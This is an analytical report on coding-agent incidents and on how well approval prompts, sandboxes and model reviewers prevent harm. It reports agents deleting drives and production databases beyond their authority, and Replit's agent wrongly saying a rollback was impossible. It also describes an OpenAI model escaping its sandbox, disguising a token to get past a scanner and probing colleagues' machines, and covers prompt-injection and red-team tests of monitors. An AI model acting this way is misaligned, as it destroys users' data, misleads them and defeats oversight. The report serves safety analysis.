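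The agent ran `rmdir /s /q d:\`, according to the AI Incident Database's *Google Antigravity Reportedly Deleted User's Entire D*. The `/q` flag suppressed the confirmation prompt Windows would have shown, and Tassos had already turned off Antigravity's own prompts. The files bypassed the Recycle Bin, and his attempts to recover them largely failed, but he had copies of most of them on another drive. Google said it was investigating.

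Tassos partly blamed himself for trusting Antigravity and partly blamed Google for letting it run an obviously dangerous command. He isn't a developer and knows only a little HTML, CSS and JavaScript. Google had advertised Antigravity to hobbyists like him as well as to professionals, so some users will struggle to judge whether a command is safe even when they see it.

### Two databases

Replit is a service that lets people build and run apps by describing what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneur community SaaStr, was trying it out and had told its agent not to change any code without his permission. The agent still deleted his live production database, according to his account in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025).

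Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change a project, but only in the conversation. Replit seems to have had no setting to enforce it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, later announced a planning-only mode, and Tom's Hardware understood him to mean that code freezes would be enforced in future.

The agent then told Lemkin that he could not roll the database back to an earlier version. He tried anyway and it worked, according to his posts quoted by LatestLY. If he had believed the agent, he might have lost the data for good. Fortune (2025) reports that Replit also improved its rollback system and began automatically separating development databases from production ones.

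The second case, in April 2026, took nine seconds. A Cursor agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was doing a routine task for PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses, when it found that a credential didn't match. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* summarises the account of Jer Crane of PocketOS, who said the agent then found another access token and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host. The volume held both the live data and the recent backups. Crane said the company hadn't realised that the token allowed this.

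An agent in Anthropic's internal log had searched for tokens in much the same way. It is unclear which Cursor mode was on, and Cursor didn't release its model reviewer until the following month.

Abdelwahab, writing for Railway, explains that a single request through the API, the interface that software uses, deleted a volume immediately, with no way to undo it. Someone who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their mind. Deployment scripts had long relied on the API to carry out requests as sent. That design was reasonable when the programs calling the API ran steps a person had written beforehand, but it became dangerous once an agent could make up the steps as it went.

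Railway has since applied the same 48-hour delay to API deletions. It recovered the database, and Abdelwahab says the customer has all its data back. PocketOS and its customers still had a 30-hour outage, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor.

### An engineer's permissions at Amazon

According to the Financial Times' *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the company's coding agent, Kiro, fix a problem in a live system in December 2025. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers lost access to the system for 13 hours. The newspaper relied on four unnamed people familiar with the matter. Amazon disputes that Kiro caused the outage.

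Amazon published a rebuttal the next day. It said the interruption was brief and affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of its 39 regions. Amazon said it had received no customer inquiries about the interruption. It blamed "user error", specifically a role with the wrong permissions, and argued that the same thing could have happened with any tool or without one.

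The two accounts could both be true. Employees told the Financial Times that Amazon treated its AI tools as extensions of the person using them and gave them the same permissions. Amazon said this engineer had broader permissions than expected. If so, the agent inherited access that the engineer shouldn't have had, and used it. A person could have done the same damage, as Amazon argues, but an engineer sent to fix a small fault might not have chosen to delete the environment.

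According to The Decoder, Amazon also told the newspaper that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. So either someone had turned the prompts off, or someone approved the deletion. A senior AWS employee said that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention", which fits the first explanation better. If someone did approve the deletion, the permission prompt failed as a safeguard. In either case, the engineers had skipped the approval by a second person that such a change would normally need.

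The newspaper also reported an earlier disruption involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had taken place elsewhere in Amazon, so the company was disputing only where it happened.

Amazon's retail business had a similar dispute in March 2026. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) quotes a briefing note that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents". According to Fortune (2026), someone removed the reference to AI from the note before the meeting it was written for. Amazon says only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI wasn't the cause. Amazon sells Kiro to other companies, so it has a commercial reason to classify such incidents as user error. Some of the employees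 who spoke to the Financial Times were sceptical of Amazon's push to use AI tools, which may have influenced their accounts too.

### Attackers who used other people's agents

In July 2025, someone inserted a "wiper" prompt, meant to make the assistant destroy data, into Amazon Q, Amazon's AI coding extension for VS Code. A person claiming responsibility said they had submitted a pull request on 13 July and been given administrator access, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). Amazon released the tampered version four days later.

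AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the breach to an access token with too many permissions in the extension's build system. The attacker used the token to add code to the project, and the release process included that code automatically. A syntax error kept the code from running, so it changed nothing on customers' machines. Users had installed the extension more than 964,000 times since its launch, but that total doesn't show how many received the tampered version.

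Amazon's approval failed here, because nobody at the company stopped the code before its release. Users could hardly have caught it, since they had installed an official update from a large vendor.

The next month, attackers succeeded with Nx, a set of tools for building software that developers install about six million times a week. They stole the project's publishing token and released malicious versions, which stayed available for four hours on 26 August 2025. Strumpflohner recounts in *S1ngularity* that a script ran during installation, searched the machine for secrets and uploaded them to public pages on GitHub. The script also tried to get the victim's AI tools to help with the search.

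The script looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the command-line version of Amazon Q, and used bypass mode to start whichever it found. Even a developer who approved every command in their own sessions had no chance to approve commands in this one, because whoever starts an agent chooses its permission mode.

The security company Wiz examined the leaked data and found that the agents had been poor accomplices. Its figures, in Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath*, show the plan failing at several points:

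- About half the victims had none of the three tools installed.
- Some tools didn't work, for example because the account had run out of credit. In some cases, Claude Code's bypass mode needed an approval that nobody was there to give.
- Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests. Gemini refused less often, but its default restriction to the working folder defeated almost a quarter of its runs.
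- Other agents searched only the folder belonging to Nx and found nothing sensitive.

The agents helped steal data in under a quarter of cases. The roughly 20,000 files they found contained fewer than 100 distinct working secrets, compared with more than 2,000 in the whole attack.

The script's ordinary code did most of the damage by copying access tokens from the places where developers usually keep them, which did not require a coding agent. More than 1,700 users had secrets exposed. The attackers then used stolen GitHub tokens to make over 6,700 private projects from at least 480 accounts public, also without needing an agent.

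The missing approval in Claude Code probably protected people who had never accepted bypass mode on that machine, but regular users of the mode had already given that approval. If so, accepting bypass mode once, for a sensible purpose, left the user slightly more exposed to a program they had never heard of. Wiz doesn't say how many victims this affected.

### Which safeguard would have helped

The table gives a judgement on whether three safeguards would have stopped the harm in each case. None of the companies tested this.

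| Incident | Permission prompt | Sandbox | Narrower credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antigravity | Yes, if the user recognised `d:\` as the whole drive | Yes, if it limited writing to the project | Not involved |
| Replit | Probably, since Lemkin had forbidden all changes | Only if it cut off the live database | Yes, with access to a test database only |
| PocketOS | Perhaps, if the user knew what the volume held | Only if it hid the token or blocked Railway | Yes |
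| Kiro | Unclear, since Kiro asks by default | Unlikely, because the task was to change a live system | Yes |
| Amazon Q | Unclear, because the code never ran | Possibly | Yes, in Amazon's build system |
| Nx | Unlikely, because installing a package looks routine | Only if it hid the tokens or blocked GitHub | Yes, in Nx's release process |

A narrower credential would have helped in five of the six cases, more than either of the other safeguards. It also doesn't depend on anyone paying attention at the right moment. But somebody has to set it up beforehand, and Crane's company didn't know its token was too powerful.

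The Nx attack is a hard test for sandboxes. Its script needed little that Cursor's default sandbox forbids. In Codex, an agent would have had to ask before installing the package, but once the user or the reviewer agreed, the install and its script would have run outside the sandbox.

A model reviewer might have stopped some of the deletions. A request to clear a cache doesn't authorise erasing a drive, and Codex's reviewer policy specifically targets agents that go looking for credentials. The Kiro incident would have been harder to stop, because an engineer who asks an agent to fix an environment may seem to have authorised drastic repairs. A reviewer would probably not have stopped the malicious versions of Nx, because they came from the project's official account.

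After these incidents, several of the companies added human approval, but only for a few consequential steps. AWS now requires a colleague's review for access to production systems, and Nx requires someone to confirm each release by hand. Railway instead delays deletions, so the owner can reverse one that nobody questioned at the time. None of the companies announced an approval prompt for every command.

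### A long-running agent at OpenAI

The most detailed account of an agent working around restrictions comes from its developer, OpenAI. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes problems with an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. OpenAI had used the model to disprove the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a long-standing claim in geometry. The model often kept trying when it met a restriction, whereas earlier models had usually stopped and gone back to the user.

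In one test, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a significant improvement. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions were to submit a pull request on GitHub, and the model followed those. The sandbox blocked access to the outside, so the model spent an hour looking for a weakness, found one and opened the pull request.

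OpenAI closed it quickly, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record submissions cite it. One of those came from Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same contest. The leaked idea was harmless, but it could not be taken back, and the same would have been true of a leaked password.

The effect resembled prompt injection because text the model read while working overrode its user's request, although nobody had planted the contest's instructions to mislead it. The model also escaped its sandbox, a safeguard that people usually treat as firm. A sandbox's limits hold only as long as its code has no flaw, and an agent that searches for an hour is more likely to find a flaw than one that gives up after the first error. A reviewer like Codex's would not have caught the escape beforehand, because the model left the sandbox without asking.

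In another case, the model saw that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and tried to get them from the server that ran the evaluation. A scanner spotted an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token and said, both in its reasoning and in its comments to the user, that it was doing so to get past the scanner.

OpenAI concludes that each step can look acceptable while the sequence leads to something nobody would have approved. In this case, though, anyone who read the model's comments would have learned its purpose without piecing the steps together. Codex's reviewer sees such comments, but Claude Code's reviewer does not and would have had to recognise the trick from the commands alone. A user checking approval prompts could also have read the comments, if they were still paying attention hours into the run.

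OpenAI paused internal use of the model. It built new tests from the failures and trained the model, which had been bad at retaining instructions over long runs, to do this better. It also added a monitor that checks the whole sequence of actions for signs that the model is bypassing a user's limits. When something looks wrong, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. OpenAI also gave users better tools for inspecting long sessions.

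To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI gives no numbers, but says the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and judged the ones they missed to be low severity. The replays couldn't reproduce the original runs exactly, so in some of them the model may have behaved better by chance.

OpenAI describes three of the misses. In one, the model unnecessarily started another Codex session in bypass mode. In another, it noticed a resource was missing and began connecting to other machines without good reason, including some that belonged to other employees, though those attempts failed. In the third, it ran a command that would have killed every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out.

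These outcomes were low-severity, but two were mild partly because something other than the monitor stopped the action. If the other employees' machines had been accessible, or the command had run, OpenAI might have rated the same decisions differently. A severity rating based on what happened doesn't measure how well the monitor would protect a company with looser access controls.

OpenAI restored limited internal access several weeks before the post and said it had seen no serious circumvention since. That is encouraging, but the period was short and OpenAI relied largely on its own monitoring to detect circumvention. It had designed the first version of the monitor to be cautious and was still adjusting it to interrupt less without weakening it.

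The case is only partly evidence about products, because OpenAI was using the model internally, under observation, and the GitHub post happened during an evaluation. Developers evaluate models partly to find out what they will do under pressure, so they may set unusually hard goals, grant unusual access or turn off safeguards that customers would have. A failure with the safeguards off shows what a model can do, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would harm an ordinary user. The NanoGPT test is more relevant to products than most because the sandbox was on and the model got through it, although a user who asks an agent to fix a failing test rarely gives it an hour to attack its sandbox.

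### What incident reports can't show

Incident reports prove that a kind of harm can happen, but they can't show how often, because nobody reports the sessions in which nothing went wrong. A deleted drive would produce the same news story whether it happened once in ten thousand Turbo sessions or once in ten million.

They also can't show whether removing prompts made harm more likely. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the study of 290 reports of damaged files, attributed 80 of them, or 28%, partly to automatic approval. How much risk that implies depends on how many sessions used automatic approval. If it was off in the other 210 cases and on in a quarter of all sessions, which is the share of Claude Code sessions that started in bypass mode, the risk per session would be only about 14% higher with it than without it. If it was instead on in one session in 20, the risk would be about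 seven times as high.

Even a correct rate of harm per session could mislead. An agent that runs without prompts may take hundreds of actions while a supervised one takes 20, so it could do more harm per session but less per action. People also choose the mode to suit the work. Someone who turns prompts off only in a disposable container will have few accidents worth reporting, but turning them off on a production system may lead to one that gets news coverage.

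Harm is more likely to be reported when people notice it. Most of the accidents described here were deletions, and a missing drive or database is obvious within minutes. If an agent copies a password into a log or sends customer data to the wrong service, the user may never find out. The Nx attack published victims' secrets on GitHub, yet Wiz found that most of the more than 50 large organisations it contacted had not known they were affected.

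These reports also omit the times an approval prompt worked, because nobody writes an article when a user refuses to let an agent delete a drive. A collection of incidents therefore makes prompts look less useful than they are. The same is true of sandboxes and model reviewers, though their vendors sometimes publish examples of what those tools stopped.

The details are often unreliable as well. The Verge warned readers to treat parts of the PocketOS story with caution because they came from the chatbot's own account. Replit's agent gave wrong information about whether the data still existed. An agent's explanation after the fact is also generated text and may not describe what caused the action, however remorseful it sounds. The OECD's entry on PocketOS, which is labelled as AI-generated, records "significant data loss", while Railway says it recovered everything.

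*CRITICAL BUG*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a case that is hard to classify. A user reported that on 21 July 2026 Antigravity wiped the C: drive of a Windows laptop after being told to delete some working folders. The user first wrote that the command had run without confirmation because automatic execution was on by default, but later complained in the thread that Antigravity asked for permission so often that users became conditioned to click "approve". The user also first reported losing decades of unrecoverable files, then said that most had synced to the cloud and only a small part was lost. Nobody has confirmed the story. If it is true, it could be a case of either missing approval or approval fatigue.

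Incident counts over time don't isolate the effect of approval either. Far more people used coding agents in 2026 than in 2024, so reports would have risen even if each session had become safer. Models also changed, users gave them harder tasks, and journalists became more interested in their mistakes. To measure the effect, someone would need to randomly assign similar users to work with or without approval prompts, then count the damage in both groups, including damage nobody had noticed. Only the vendors have enough users and detailed enough logs to do this on ordinary work.

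## Tests of human approval against model reviewers

No vendor appears to have published a randomised trial of human approval on ordinary work. The closest is an experiment with paid testers, which Anthropic reported in August 2026 when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It also reported an analysis of real sessions and two sets of attacks by outside companies. Anthropic concluded that auto mode "matched or outperformed manual review" on every measure, but it gave results for manual review only in the experiment and the session analysis.

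### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in which they answered permission prompts in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured.

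Testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89.0%). Anthropic also reported how often each caught a command that the other let through, which gives the full breakdown:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

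Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone, and the testers would still have had to answer all their prompts.

The testers refused only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 missed commands instead of 6. Perhaps some of the missed commands looked harmless. An engineer skilled enough to catch 80% of the commands that auto mode missed would have raised combined detection to about 98%.

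### How much of this was fatigue

Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's refusal rate stayed level. The testers' decline is more direct evidence of approval fatigue than the high approval rates in ordinary use, because Anthropic knew which commands in the test were dangerous.

However, each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say how the timing of the command was chosen. If the timing was random, the fall probably reflects fatigue. But if testers who clicked quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts, the late group may have been less careful from the start.

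Fatigue during the session also can't explain why 83% of testers approved a dangerous command early on. If the early rate had held throughout, testers would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143, and still missed more than 870. Some may not have understood the command, some may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. These problems need different solutions. Fewer prompts might help people who are tired, but someone who can't read a shell command needs a clearer explanation of what it will do.

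### How far the experiment carries

The testers had nothing to lose, whereas a developer who approves the wrong deletion may lose a week's work. It is also unclear how much they knew about software, because Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in its text but "paid developers" in the caption of its chart, as reproduced by Willison. The result is therefore better evidence about habitual clicking than about how a careful engineer would protect a production system.

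Participants in Yan's study did better than Anthropic's testers, refusing 60% of overreaching actions. But those actions involved everyday tasks and came up often, whereas the testers had to spot a single dangerous command, sometimes after dozens of ordinary ones.

The planted commands may also have been easier for auto mode to catch than the dangerous actions agents take in real work. Most of the misses Anthropic examined in March came from the reviewer reading too much into a user's instruction. If a planted command had nothing to do with the tester's task, the reviewer would have had no instruction to misread in that way. Anthropic doesn't say how closely the commands were related to the tasks.

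The study also doesn't report how many different commands it used. If there were nine, each shown to 117 testers, auto mode could have scored 89% by always blocking eight and always missing the ninth. Its score would then depend heavily on which nine commands the study included. The large number of testers makes the human result fairly precise, but it doesn't make auto mode's score precise unless the commands varied too.

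The experiment also lacks a false-alarm rate. An approver that refused every request would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands but made the agent useless. Auto mode had a false-alarm rate of 0.4% in Anthropic's March evaluation, but Anthropic has since changed the reviewer. In the August post, Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the reviewer was useful without slowing legitimate work. That figure doesn't separate false alarms from blocks that prevented harm.

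Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, but the difference of 75 percentage points is large. For people who click through prompts, these weaknesses could shrink the difference considerably without reversing it. They matter much more for engineers who read each command, because the experiment may have included few such engineers. A better test would have engineers work on copies of their own projects, use dangerous commands that arise naturally from the task, and count how many harmless commands each approver refused.

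### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. The accounts had all opted in to the use of their data for training and analysis. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10. The model also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

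Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained harm at severity level 7 or higher that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a gap at every severity level it tested, but didn't publish the number of sessions, so outsiders can't calculate how much of the gap could be due to chance.

The percentages apply only to flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't say how often it flagged sessions in each mode. If each mode had 100,000 sessions, and Anthropic's systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, the published percentages would mean 63 harmful sessions under manual approval and 72 under auto mode. Auto mode would then look slightly worse. If the systems flagged both modes equally often, auto mode would look much better.

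The meaning of the percentages also depends on what triggers a flag. They come closer to measuring how often each kind of approval fails if the systems flag every dangerous attempt, including those that the user or the reviewer stopped. If the systems mostly flag harm that has already happened, the percentages can't measure this because they leave out the successful blocks.

Users also chose their own mode at the time. Engineers who worked on production systems may have kept manual approval because a mistake there would be serious. Their sessions would contain more production-level harm simply because they had access to production. Auto mode had launched only for newer models, which may have attempted fewer dangerous actions.

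Even a fair comparison of the two modes wouldn't show whether the reviewer judges commands better than a person who sees them, because only auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules. Some of the harm under manual approval may have come from commands that those rules let through without a prompt. Suspending the rules would be an advantage of auto mode, but one separate from the reviewer's judgement.

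Unlike the experiment, the analysis covers harm to people's actual work. It found a difference in the same direction, but the 6.3% and 2.4% figures don't show how much harm a user would avoid by switching.

### Attacks placed in real coding sessions

Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a pilot in which the AI safety company looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's reviewer. Apollo's researchers inserted failures of varying severity into records of real coding sessions and checked whether the reviewer would block them. They also used existing tests such as MonitoringBench and attacks they adapted as they went.

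According to Anthropic, the pilot lasted two weeks. Apollo shared a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more information, such as whether a project was public and whether it contained unsaved work. Apollo then tested the new version on other attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught.

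Across the shared and unseen attacks together, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The changes on the unseen attacks roughly match this drop. If the old reviewer missed 120 of 1,000 attacks, catching half of those would leave 60. Missing 2% of the 880 attacks that the old reviewer caught would add about 18, for a new miss rate of nearly 8%.

This is good evidence that the changes helped, because Apollo tested both versions on the same attacks and Anthropic couldn't tailor its changes to the ones it hadn't seen. But the combined 7% miss rate includes attacks that Anthropic had already studied, and Anthropic didn't publish a separate rate for the others. It also warns against expecting the same rate in real use, since the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted.

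Apollo's own account gives no miss rates, but it covers questions that apply to any reviewer, such as when to intervene. Blocking harmful code as soon as the agent writes it may stop work that would never have caused damage, but waiting until the agent runs or publishes the code leaves fewer chances to stop it. Apollo also says that developers need to decide what counts as permission from a user who may leave an agent running for days. Apollo has a commercial interest in this kind of work, since it is developing its own monitoring product, Watcher, and was looking for more companies whose reviewers it could test.

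### The prompt injection comparison

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether hidden instructions could lead agents to do serious harm, such as leaking private data or committing financial fraud. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, which it did not share with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. It developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models in the results.

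| | Bypass mode or Full Access | Model reviewer on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded. With 720 attempts per setting, 137 attacks succeeded against Codex with Full Access and 42 with Auto-review. For Claude, 0.09% is two successes in 2,160 attempts, if Anthropic averaged the same three models.

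Auto mode therefore had almost nothing left to stop. Claude Code did better than Codex in this test mainly because the Claude models themselves resisted the attacks. Claude Code in auto mode resisted these 72 scenarios very well, but the test provides little evidence of what auto mode contributed. To measure that, Trajectory Labs would have needed attacks that regularly succeeded against Claude in bypass mode.

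The test may be more informative about OpenAI's reviewer, even though Codex did worse overall. Successful attacks fell by about 69% when Auto-review replaced Full Access. Some of that reduction could come from the sandbox, which Full Access also turns off.

If every attempt were independent, zero successes in 720 attempts would still be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% for each model. But each scenario was run 10 times, and if all 10 runs tended to end the same way, the limit would be closer to 4%.

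The setup also limits the comparison between companies. Trajectory Labs gave both products its own set of browser tools instead of the companies' browser extensions, which have additional safeguards. OpenAI's model was more vulnerable in browser tasks, so leaving out those safeguards may have affected Codex more. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available on 17 July, and OpenAI updated Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results. OpenAI doesn't appear to have responded or released a new test using the same attacks.

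The day after the announcement, Willison accepted that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but wanted more independent confirmation of the prompt injection result. Later that month, Willison (2026) shared a claim by the security researcher Johann Rehberger that he could defeat auto mode with Opus 5 about 80% of the time. Both results could be correct, because Trajectory Labs used a fixed set of attacks developed against an older model, while Rehberger needed only one that worked against the current product.

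### Tests by outside researchers

Ambiguous requests are much harder for the reviewer than clearly dangerous commands. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode within two weeks of its launch on 128 requests for work on servers and similar infrastructure. Each request had a clear purpose but was vague about what the agent could touch, how far the effects might spread or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode missed 81.0% of those that exceeded the agent's authority.

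One reason is that 36.8% of all actions were edits inside the project, which Claude Code doesn't send to the reviewer. Ji and colleagues found that such an edit could have the same effect as a dangerous command. This happened most often in clean-up tasks, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions.

The reviewer also did poorly on the 160 actions it did see. It missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones, so on these tasks it was about as likely to block a harmless action as a dangerous one.

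Ji and colleagues don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's 17% figure, because they deliberately chose unclear cases. Many requests in ordinary work are clearer. But the result shows where a user has an advantage over any reviewer. If someone asks an agent to delete old test servers without saying which ones, the reviewer has to infer which servers they mean from the conversation, while the user may already know. Ji and colleagues didn't test people on the same actions, so their study can't show how often users would have used that knowledge.

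*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested a later version of auto mode on 682 tasks from the SABER test, in which the obvious way to carry out a reasonable request causes harm. Harm occurred in 14.8% of tasks with auto mode and in 19.7% when a simpler agent program ran every command without approval. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, but that doesn't rule out a real difference.

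The researchers ran another system inside Claude Code that allows a closer comparison. It showed the agent a summary of its changes after each command but blocked nothing. Harm occurred in 21.2% of those tasks, and the confidence interval doesn't overlap with auto mode's. However, auto mode completed fewer tasks without harm, 44.0% compared with 54.1%. Its blocks seem to have prevented some damage but also hindered useful work.

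The researchers used Claude Code's official software and rules, but a Chinese model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did the work and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, acted as the reviewer. Neither result therefore measures the product that Anthropic's customers use, and Anthropic's own reviewer model might have performed better or worse.

In another test, the researchers hid the harm in a program that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a safe counterpart with the same request and command but a harmless program. Auto mode blocked the command in 3.9% of the dangerous tasks and 3.9% of the safe ones. A stricter reviewer would have blocked more of both, so it wouldn't have solved the problem. A permission prompt would also look identical in both cases.

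The researchers proposed a different kind of reviewer, Caper, which runs each command in a disposable environment, records what changed and then asks a model whether to keep the result. Caper blocked the harmful command in 84.3% of the dangerous tasks and blocked 1.0% of their safe counterparts. A version in which a model read the relevant files and predicted the effects before the command ran worked less well. Harm occurred in only 3.9% of the dangerous tasks, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe ones. The researchers didn't test Cursor, whose reviewer also reads files before it decides.

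Caper can't undo anything that leaves the disposable environment, so it works with the network turned off. It could show that a command tried to contact a cloud provider, but it couldn't safely test deleting a live database there. Wu and colleagues also built their own test with the twins, and none of their tests included an attacker who knew how Caper worked.

They left Codex out because its reviewer receives only requests to leave the sandbox, so most of the harmful actions would never have reached it. This also complicates any comparison between Claude Code and Codex. Testing both on identical actions could be unfair to Codex if its sandbox would have handled some of them, while testing the complete products couldn't separate the reviewer's effect from the sandbox's.

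The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested another of Anthropic's safeguards, an internal monitor that checks coding agents' actions before they run. AISI's *How our new Control Red Team is stress-testing frontier monitors* reports weaknesses in every version it tested. It gives no miss rate and doesn't describe how closely the monitor resembles auto mode. AISI acknowledges that finding weaknesses is different from estimating how likely an agent is to get past a monitor, which it treats as an open research question.

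No independent tests of the reviewers in Cursor, VS Code and Antigravity appear to be available. The main evidence on Codex's reviewer comes from OpenAI and from the test that Anthropic commissioned.

### Why the miss rates do not form a trend

Anthropic's published miss rates include 17%, 11% and 7%, which could look like steady improvement. They come from different tests:

| Dangerous actions given to auto mode | Published in 2026 | Miss rate |
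|---|---|---|
| 52 real overeager actions | March | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic data leaks | March | 5.7% |
| Ambiguous infrastructure work, actions the reviewer saw | April | 70.3% |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | August | 11% |
| Apollo's synthetic attacks, after Anthropic's changes | August | 7% |

The March reviewer missed overeager actions about three times as often as data leaks, so changing the mix of cases would have been enough to produce the later numbers, even with no improvement in the reviewer. It would have missed about 11% of cases if half had been overeager actions and half data leaks, and about 7% if only a tenth had been overeager actions.

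The order of the tests is unclear, so it doesn't support a trend either. Apollo published its account of the pilot on 13 July, but Anthropic doesn't say when the paid testers took part. The 11% may have been measured before or after the changes that brought Apollo's figure down to 7%.

The same problem affects comparisons between companies, since nobody has published auto mode's results on the cases that Trębacz and colleagues used to test OpenAI's reviewer. Apollo's fall from 12% to 7% is better evidence of improvement because it compares two versions on the same attacks. To compare vendors this way, an outside evaluator would need to give every reviewer the same hidden set of dangerous and harmless actions, and have experienced engineers judge those actions too.
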